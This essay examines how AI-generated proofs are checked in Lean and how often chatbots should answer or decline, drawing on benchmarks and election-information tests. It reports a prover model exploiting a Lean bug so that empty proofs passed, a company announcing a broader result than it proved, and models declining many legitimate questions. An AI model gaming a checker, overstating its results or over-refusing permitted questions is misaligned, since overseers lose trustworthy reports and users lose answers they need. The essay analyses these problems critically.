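The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run Lean on a published proof, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics. But a reader who does this still relies on Lean. Rute's *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, lists past failures. In 2025, one user found a bug in Lean's kernel that could have let it accept a false proof, and Lean's developers fixed it. That year another user noticed that some proofs by the AI model DeepSeek-Prover V2 proved nothing, because they exploited a bug in an old version of Lean that silently filled a gap with "sorry", the word that marks a missing proof. A model rewarded for every proof Lean accepts has an incentive to find such bugs, which is a good reason to test Lean harder when machines write the proofs.

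A reader also has to accept the axioms, the statements that a proof assumes without proving. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and this list would have exposed the DeepSeek problem. An author may have an honest reason to add an axiom, such as to stand in for an earlier result that is too hard to translate. Rute thinks each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

Lean can't check whether the theorem it has verified is the one people care about. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Suppose someone writes it in Lean as "for every number *N*, there are primes *p* and *q*, both greater than *N*, that differ by at most 2". This version allows *p* and *q* to be the same prime, so it follows from the fact that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved more than 2,000 years ago. The mistake is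 easy to miss because two different large primes that differ by at most 2 must differ by exactly 2. Lean would correctly accept a proof of this version, but a newspaper would be wrong to report it as a proof of the twin prime conjecture. Requiring *q* to equal *p* + 2 fixes the statement.

Contradictory assumptions can also make a computer check misleading. If a file assumes that *n* is less than 3 and greater than 5, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about *n*, because no such number exists.

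A person therefore has to read the definitions and the theorem, though not the proof, which may be hundreds of times longer. Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, lets someone trustworthy write the statement in advance, then checks that the submitted file proves exactly that statement. This works well for famous conjectures. But the mathematician Timothy Chow says in the same discussion that, for an ordinary lemma in a new paper, an average referee would struggle to tell whether the Lean version matches the English one. Terence Tao has announced *Palomar*, a registry of Lean-verified mathematics, because people who aren't experts in Lean find these checks difficult.

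### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, released on 26 October 2026, shows how much a Lean check can settle. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which 许 (2026) explains with switches in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The question is whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule.

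With *n* switches there are 2ⁿ settings, so ten switches give about 1,000 and a few hundred give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Known shortcuts reduced the work, but it still grew exponentially. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi hypothesized that it always will, with every method needing at least 2ᵟⁿ steps in the worst case for some fixed δ above zero. If δ were 0.1, for example, every ten extra switches would double that minimum.

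OpenAI's model found a method that takes roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*) steps, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026). Because √log *n* grows without limit, the number of extra switches needed to double the work also grows without limit, so no fixed δ can be right. But √log *n* grows extremely slowly. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The theorem is true and important, but it does not mean that computers can now solve such puzzles faster.

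Szeider also read the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses what OpenAI intended, but for a weaker bound than the one in the paper's main theorem. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis, so Lean has confirmed the refutation. The paper's exact running time depends on the written argument, which a reader who saw only the words "verified in Lean" wouldn't know.

Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. By 1 November, his and Bill Gasarch's blog, *Computational Complexity* (2026), was already discussing the consequences, on the stated assumption that the proofs were correct. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, also checked in Lean. An internal Claude model found its core without human input. Hexagon, the website that hosts the paper,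 labels it "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". Two independent proofs make it much less likely that a bug in Lean or a badly written statement explains the result.

### Why the Yang–Mills proof went to a committee

On the same day, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. Five outside experts examined the proof, and Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) accepted it in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*.

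A committee has more to do here than it would for 3-SAT, which a programmer can define in a few lines. Only someone who knows the field can say whether a formal definition captures what physicists mean when they ask whether the theory exists. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the human work the proof depends on. Lean can't detect that, because missing credit doesn't affect whether a proof is valid.

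### How mathematicians accept each other's proofs

Mathematicians normally accept human proofs without a computer check. Authors write for other experts and leave out steps those experts can supply, and journal referees read the paper. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture about packing spheres. Riehl recounts that twelve referees spent four years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but couldn't check all the computer calculations. Hales then started a project to translate the whole proof into a form that proof assistants could check, which took eleven years.

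Few papers get such attention. Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky found mistakes in his own well-studied papers and concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust the author and it resembles arguments they know. Refereeing can also fail badly. *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (Allender and Williams, 2025) argues that a journal article claiming to prove that P is not equal to NP made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms and fell far short of a proof.

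Riehl nevertheless thinks the system works well overall, partly because mathematicians are careful about claiming to have a proof. In Buzzard's *Discussion* (2025), an online thread about her talk, she adds that the theorem is often true even when a human proof contains a mistake. In Blanchard's *Emily Riehl, proof validation of AI-generated math* (2025), a thread among category theorists, Matteo Capucci says that readers rely on authors' training and on the reputation they would lose by being wrong. A model has no such training or reputation, and it can produce proofs faster than anyone can read them.

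### A proposed rule and a common practice

For these reasons, Riehl proposes that mathematicians refuse to count an AI-generated text as a proof unless it comes with a full computer formalisation. A proof assistant must accept the formalisation, and human experts must referee both the formalisation and the text. She calls this "deliberately a higher standard than for human-generated proofs".

No journal or mathematical society seems to have adopted such a rule. The arXiv ban reported by CERN Courier requires authors to check AI output but doesn't require a computer to check it. AI companies have so far released Lean proofs by choice, though they have good reason to. According to Scientific American, journal editors are receiving more AI proofs than they can vet, so an unchecked one may wait in a queue.

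Chow objects to a formal rule mainly because many proofs are partly human and partly artificial. He once sat on a committee that gave a prize to a proof that depended on a Mathematica notebook, and he had to email one of the authors to get a crucial component. He also expects people to lie about using a chatbot if admitting it would mean months of work with a proof assistant. Rute had already met a mathematician who hid that a language model gave him the key idea for his thesis.

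The worry about labour has since weakened. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalise and verify a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. This supports Evans and colleagues' argument that machines can meet a high standard more easily than people can. If a company's model can formalise a proof in a day, there is little reason to leave the checking to referees. The release also shows why someone must read the statement being proved, since OpenAI published a narrower result than it had announced to the press.

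### An AI idea with human authors

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song took a more traditional route in November 2026. They posted an algorithm that finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network, in time proportional to the network's size and without random choices. They write, in a passage quoted in Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify the argument.

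They have vouched for the proof, much as Sparrow and Flenady think somebody must, and readers can hold them to the same standard as any other authors. A reader who finds a gap on page 12 can ask Khanna about it. Their vouching is weaker evidence of correctness than a Lean proof of the right statement, because three careful people can overlook the same mistake. But readers get an argument that at least three people understand, and the disclosure lets readers credit the ideas accurately.

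### Why a train time can't come with a proof

Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* argues that people should demand formally verifiable proofs from AI when mathematical accuracy matters, but concedes that not every use of AI is "so black and white". Lean can check a theorem because the theorem follows from definitions and axioms, all of which can be in the file, but it can't check whether the last train leaves at 23:40, because that depends on what the railway does tonight.

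A programmer could put the timetable into Lean and prove that 23:40 is the latest departure listed. This would catch a chatbot that misread the table, but it wouldn't help if the railway had moved the train to 23:25 that afternoon. The proof would assume that the timetable was correct, and the traveller would still have to take somebody's word for that. Most claims about medicine, history or the news also rest on facts that a proof would have to assume, and many are too vague to write in a formal language. For these, the best evidence a machine can offer is usually a citation that supports the claim, which shows much less than a proof does.

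### Correct but not yet understood

Even in mathematics, people want to know why a theorem is true, not only that it is. Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of a theorem about quantum games in 2016, and the stronger version remained one of his favourite problems until OpenAI's model proved it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes the proof correct, citing its reported Lean formalisation, but he has not yet had time to digest it and understand why the theorem is true.

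Tao explains in Buzzard's thread that a machine's proof can pass every test and may still lack signs of what people learn while looking for a proof. They try strategies that fail and compare their work with earlier papers, and some of what they learn shows in how they order the argument or choose their notation. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis goes further and values the intuitions gained from proving a theorem above the proof itself. *Epistemic Value of Proof* argues that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have value as knowledge. A perfect proof may teach its readers nothing, and a flawed one can introduce an idea that others use for decades.

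This complaint concerns what a proof is for and gives no reason to doubt the theorem. An engineer who only needs to know that a method works can use a checked result without understanding the proof. People also write unreadable proofs, though they can usually explain them at a blackboard.

OpenAI partly accepts the point. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says that it asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, it approached Ryan Williams, one of the two critics of the faulty journal article. According to 许, Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, and OpenAI neither paid the group nor asked for confidentiality. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the group produced a clearer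 one before the release. Although Lean could check the proof, people who want to build on it still have difficulty reading it. A working group plans to write a version that humans can read in full and to discuss it at a meeting in 2027.

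## What a stricter standard costs users

An AI company can meet a stricter standard for a theorem by attaching a Lean proof, without withholding any answers from users. Most questions have no such proof, and the easiest way to meet the standard for those is to have the chatbot answer less often. Users then get fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

### How sure a chatbot should be before answering

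In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. An unsure student should always guess, because even a 10% chance of being right is worth a tenth of a point on average. Most tests of language models work this way. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They also asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

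They propose that each test should state how confident a model must be before it answers. Call this threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) is greater than *t*(1 − *p*). Multiplying out gives *p* − *pt* on one side and *t* − *pt* on the other, so the condition is simply that *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. (The paper's own list gives the penalty as 2, apparently by mistake.)

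Suppose people ask a chatbot 100 questions. It is 95% sure of its answers to 60 of them and 50% sure of the other 40, and its confidence is accurate. If it answers everything, it gets 77 right and 23 wrong. If it declines the 40 doubtful questions, it gets 57 right and 3 wrong.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score for answering all 100 | Score for answering only the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
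| 0% | 0 | 77 | 57 |
| 50% | 1 | 54 | 54 |
| 75% | 3 | 8 | 48 |
| 90% | 9 | −130 | 30 |
| 96% | 24 | −475 | −15 |

At a 75% threshold, declining the doubtful questions raises the score from 8 to 48, but users lose 20 correct answers. At 96%, the chatbot does best by never answering, which scores 0. Users would then avoid 3 wrong answers to the easier questions but lose 57 right ones. Raising the threshold from 90% to 96% would have this effect, even though a regulator might consider it a small adjustment.

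The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Kalai and colleagues agree that penalties would ideally reflect this harm, but consider that impractical because it varies with the problem, the application and the user. Still, if a right answer benefits the user by *B* and a wrong one harms her by *H*, both compared with no answer, the chatbot should answer when *p*, the probability that its answer is right, is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*).

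The traveller asking about the last train may be able to check a departure board at the other end of the station. If so, a right answer saves her a walk, which is worth perhaps £2 to her, while a wrong one costs her a £60 taxi. The answer is worth giving only if its chance of being right is above a threshold of 60/62, or about 97%. If the board is broken and there is nobody else to ask, she would take the taxi without an answer. A right answer then saves her £60, and a wrong one only makes her wait for nothing, a loss of perhaps £15, so the threshold falls to 15/75, or 20%.

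So the same question can call for very different thresholds, depending on what the user would otherwise do. A clerk who was as confident as the machine, and whom the traveller would believe as readily, should use the same threshold, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether a machine is answering.

Air Canada had to compensate Moffatt for its chatbot's wrong answer, but he would have had no such claim if the chatbot had told him to phone the airline. If companies are liable only for wrong answers, they have a reason to make their chatbots refuse too often, while most benchmarks reward guessing.

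### What a "hallucination rate" leaves out

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that penalises wrong guesses. Its 6,000 questions cover subjects such as law, health and engineering, and are meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answers (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). One asks for the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place. Models can't search the web and are told to answer only if they are confident.

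The benchmark's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer loses one point, as in Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 50%. This is lenient, since a model with 51% confidence in an answer should give it. But only three of the 36 models at launch scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

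Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions answered wrongly among those the model did not answer correctly. The rest are questions it declined or got partly right. When the benchmark launched in 2025, the rate was 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, 64% for xAI's Grok 4 and 26% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku.

The first figure excludes every question GPT-5 got right, so it doesn't mean that 81% of the model's answers were false. To work out how many false answers users would see, we also need the model's accuracy. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 60%. It gives wrong answers to 12 of the other 20. A second model with a rate of only 20% gives 14 wrong answers if it gets just 30 questions right.

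Haiku declined to answer more often than GPT-5, which reduced its errors without making any particular answer much more believable. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and about 49% incorrectly, while Haiku answered only 16% correctly and about 22% incorrectly, less than half as many of each. If we leave out partly correct answers, each model was right a little over 40% of the time when it answered.

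A more cautious model can make fewer false claims while giving as many correct answers. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares two small open models that each correctly described 38.8% of the things it asked about. Llama-3.1-8B gave false descriptions of 30% and Gemma-2-9B of 59%, and most of the difference arose because Llama declined more often. This doesn't prove that Llama's caution lost it no correct answers, since it might have guessed some of the declined questions correctly. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half the questions in the same test, which *KGHaluBench* describes as a serious limit on their usefulness.

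Declining to answer doesn't always protect users from falsehoods. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about things that don't exist. It examined 64 replies in which models had declined to answer and found that 11 (17%) still contained invented or incorrect information, usually because the model had gone on to discuss something related. A developer who counts refusals as safe will miss these errors.

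These tests measure what models can answer without looking anything up. A chatbot with access to the timetable can check it when its confidence is low, so the traveller waits a few seconds instead of going without an answer. Jackson and colleagues think models that can identify the limits of their knowledge are particularly suited to this, because they can search only when they need to.

### Answering voters or sending them to officials

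Voting rules are a good test of when a chatbot should decline to answer, because a wrong answer can cause someone to lose their vote and the chatbot can refer people to election officials instead. Several groups tested chatbots on these rules before the November 2026 US midterms.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products using questions that people commonly type into Google. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote stated something wrong or out of date. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four, and ChatGPT in one in ten.

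Anthropic disputed the result for Claude, saying that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive (McQue, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR, 2026). The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the web interface.

Gardner, the nonprofit's founder, argues that AI systems that can't get simple facts right shouldn't provide them. Whether voters would be better off depends on what they do after a refusal. Of 1,000 voters who ask how to vote, about 59 would get a potentially misleading answer. If the chatbots instead sent all 1,000 to an official website, and more than 59 gave up or misread the rules, refusing would do more harm than answering. This assumes that the two failures are equally bad and that everyone who gets a misleading answer acts on it. The tests counted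 errors in answers but not how many referred voters found the right information, so they don't show whether refusing is better. They do make referral look much better for a chatbot that is wrong a third of the time than for one that is wrong a tenth of the time.

The difficulty of the question also matters. In June 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, tested six models on the rules in ten states, chosen partly because their rules had changed or were in dispute. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) found in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* that 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were incomplete or unclear, and 12% were wrong or outdated, which is close to the figure in Gardner's report. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%.

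*AI and Elections* (2026), by States United, a group that works on election administration, reported much better results for more routine questions. It found no factual errors in 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI early in 2026, although some responses were only lists of links. A few months earlier, the two systems had made errors in 7–8% of responses. A chatbot can therefore reasonably tell people how to register but send them to an official when a rule has just changed or depends on their circumstances. Still, no question is completely safe, since Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

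Referrals also vary in quality. In February 2026, during the States United study, Google replaced many of its written election summaries with lists of links. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, but the share of responses that mentioned the state's official election website fell from 56% to zero. A voter who gets ten links with no explanation has to work out which one to trust. ChatGPT usually gave a better referral to people looking for their nearest polling place. It mentioned the state's website in 88% of those answers, compared with 34% of its answers to other questions, probably because it couldn't know where the voter lived. *KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which a model that declines to answer tells the user where to find reliable information.

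A chatbot can also answer and refer the voter in the same reply, or draw its answer from official data. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to use a database from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit. This should help with deadlines and polling places, but such partnerships at OpenAI and Anthropic did not prevent significant errors in a Washington Post test. Schaul and Duncan (2026) describe the test in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*. Six chatbots produced more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the country, and ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist. However, because one invented candidate spoils a voter guide, a complete guide is much harder to get right than a registration deadline.

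Spanish speakers who ask about voting get fewer and worse answers than English speakers. According to Gardner, 32% of responses to voting questions in Spanish were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 55% of Spanish answers as accurate and complete, 16 percentage points fewer than in English. If developers applied one confidence threshold to both languages, Spanish speakers would probably get even more refusals. Referrals to official sources may also help them less, because only 15% of the official sources cited in the Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish. Better answers in Spanish would help these voters more than additional refusals would.

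### Hedging, delay and claims without a source

Instead of declining a doubtful question, a chatbot can answer it and say that it isn't sure, but this helps users only if it doesn't also hedge the answers that don't need it. In the example with 100 questions, it could put "probably" in front of the 40 answers it was 50% sure of. Users would keep the 20 right answers, and if they checked all 40, they would catch 20 of the 23 wrong ones. If a cautious developer put "probably" in front of all 100 answers, users who checked 40 at random would catch only about nine wrong ones.

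De la Fuente and colleagues found that models hedged too little where voters needed it, often stating a firm rule when the answer depended on the voter's situation or the law had recently changed. For an Ohio voter who has missed the deadline for changing her address, a useful answer would take a sentence or two to say what her options depend on and which office can confirm them. Precise probabilities for everything would be tiresome, and Kalai and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday.

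Users may also ignore hedges, just like many of Jones and colleagues' students ignored a general warning. Expressing doubt about a specific answer may work better, but when a mistake would be very harmful and the user is unlikely to check, declining to answer can still be safer.

Delay is harder to assess because these studies measured accuracy, not waiting time. Taking ten minutes to verify an answer would hardly matter for a question about next month's registration deadline, but it would make a chatbot useless to someone asking about the last train at 23:35. Pre-release testing also causes delay, because people keep using the old system until the new one passes. In States United's tests, error rates fell from 7–8% to zero in about four months, though the two rounds covered different states, so the systems may not have improved that much. But if a regulator had needed four months to approve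 the improved versions, users would have encountered more errors in the meantime.

A strict duty to cite sources would also remove many correct answers that no source states. Kalai and colleagues asked models how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK". Probably no authoritative page answers this, but anyone can count the letters. A chatbot that spells out the word and counts gives better evidence than a link. The same is true of arithmetic, or of an explanation of why a paragraph is confusing. For such claims, it makes more sense to require chatbots to show their working than to cite a source.

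Other claims follow from several sources together. Suppose one official page says that people who move between counties must register again, and another gives the new county's deadline. A voter who asks what to do about her move needs both rules, and there may be no page that describes her case. The chatbot should cite both and explain how it combined them.

Some true and useful information is poorly documented, such as how a small office usually handles late forms. A rule that allows only citable claims would favour subjects that people have written a lot about. The political scientist Yamil Velez has a similar worry about elections. He thinks current AI tools probably benefit more vocal candidates, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. A chatbot could still pass on undocumented information if it clearly labelled it as unsourced.

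### People with nobody else to ask

If a chatbot refuses to explain an eviction notice and suggests asking an expert, a person with a lawyer in the family loses little, but someone who can't afford a lawyer may have to guess. By the threshold rule, the chatbot should need less confidence to answer the second person, because a right answer is worth more to her. This holds only if a wrong answer wouldn't leave her much worse off than guessing would. The chatbot should still tell her about any free legal advice nearby.

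Voters often have nobody to ask about the less prominent contests on their ballots. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people who asked Claude about the elections wanted information, such as how to register, but that those asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help weighing their options or deciding how to vote. A chatbot can reasonably refuse to choose for them. But if it also refuses to explain what a ballot measure would do, some voters will decide from the measure's title or leave the question blank.

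Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people should consider the alternative, since few voters will spend hours researching their choices in a county clerk's office. He said he would have recommended an ordinary internet search a year earlier, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, similarly wants people to compare AI with existing search tools, which were never perfectly useful or neutral.

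These comparisons go out of date quickly. In a 2024 test described in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, expert testers rated about half of chatbots' election answers as inaccurate. Llama 2's answers, from Meta, included the false claim that Californians could vote by text message. Those results would have been a good reason for a rule making chatbots refuse nearly all election questions. But if nobody had revised that rule, voters in 2026 would have lost mostly correct answers from the better systems.

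### Whether a larger audience calls for a higher threshold

A larger audience multiplies the benefit of a chatbot's correct answers as well as the harm of its mistakes. Audience size alone therefore doesn't justify a stricter standard, though people often argue that it does. Suppose an answer is 90% likely to be right, and that a right answer benefits each user by 1 unit while a wrong one harms each user by 5. One user gains 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 units on average, and a million users gain 400,000. If the chatbot declines to answer because its audience is so large, users lose that entire expected gain. With these values, answering helps users on average whenever the answer is more than 5/6 (about 83%) likely to be right, regardless of how many users there are.

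That calculation assumes that the harm to one person doesn't depend on how many others get the same wrong answer, but in an election it can. Suppose 1,000 clerks each tell 100 voters the registration deadline, and each clerk has a 5% chance of having the wrong date. About 50 clerks will be wrong and will mislead about 5,000 voters. If one chatbot answers all 100,000 voters and has the same 5% chance of being wrong, the average number misled is still 5,000, but the chatbot will mislead either everyone or no one. Misleading 100,000 voters could change a result that misleading 5,000 would not, so the harm per voter is greater and the chatbot should need stronger evidence before it answers.

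Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. If two sources are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. If they make the same errors, both will be wrong 10% of the time, and the person who asked will take their agreement as confirmation.

De la Fuente and colleagues found errors of this kind. For 2026, Arizona gave voters five calendar days after an election to confirm a signature that officials couldn't verify, but every model except Google's Gemini gave the old limit of five business days in at least one answer. After a Tuesday election, the correct period ends on Sunday and the old one on the following Tuesday, so a voter who believed the chatbots could be two days late. All six models also gave an outdated answer, in at least one language, about whether Pennsylvania could reject a postal ballot solely because the date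 on its envelope was missing or incorrect.

The researchers attribute the Arizona result to a lack of easily found, up-to-date information rather than to faults in individual models. A volunteer at a voter helpline who read the same old pages might make the same mistake. Textbooks and news agencies can spread shared errors too, so this is a reason to expect more of any source that many people rely on, human or machine. Chatbots may have an additional problem because their sources increasingly come from other AI systems. Schaul and Duncan found that errors in the voter guides often came from websites that also appeared to have been made with AI, so a link that looks like independent support may only lead to another machine's mistake.

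Over-trust can also justify a higher threshold, because people who trust an answer too much take bigger risks on it. For the traveller with no departure board, a wrong answer meant only a £15 wait. If she is so sure of the chatbot that she turns down a friend's offer of a lift, a wrong answer could cost her £60. If a right answer is still worth £60 to her, the threshold then rises from 20% to 50%. A clear hedge might lower it again by persuading her to ask the friend to wait.

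A large audience justifies more work before answering. An hour spent checking Arizona's deadline is too much for one voter's question, but shared among 100,000 voters it comes to a few hundredths of a second each. Someone at the company could phone the Arizona secretary of state's office, which would be unreasonable to expect of a passer-by. The developer can also correct the answer once for everybody, whereas an election office would have to retrain every clerk who had learned the old rule.
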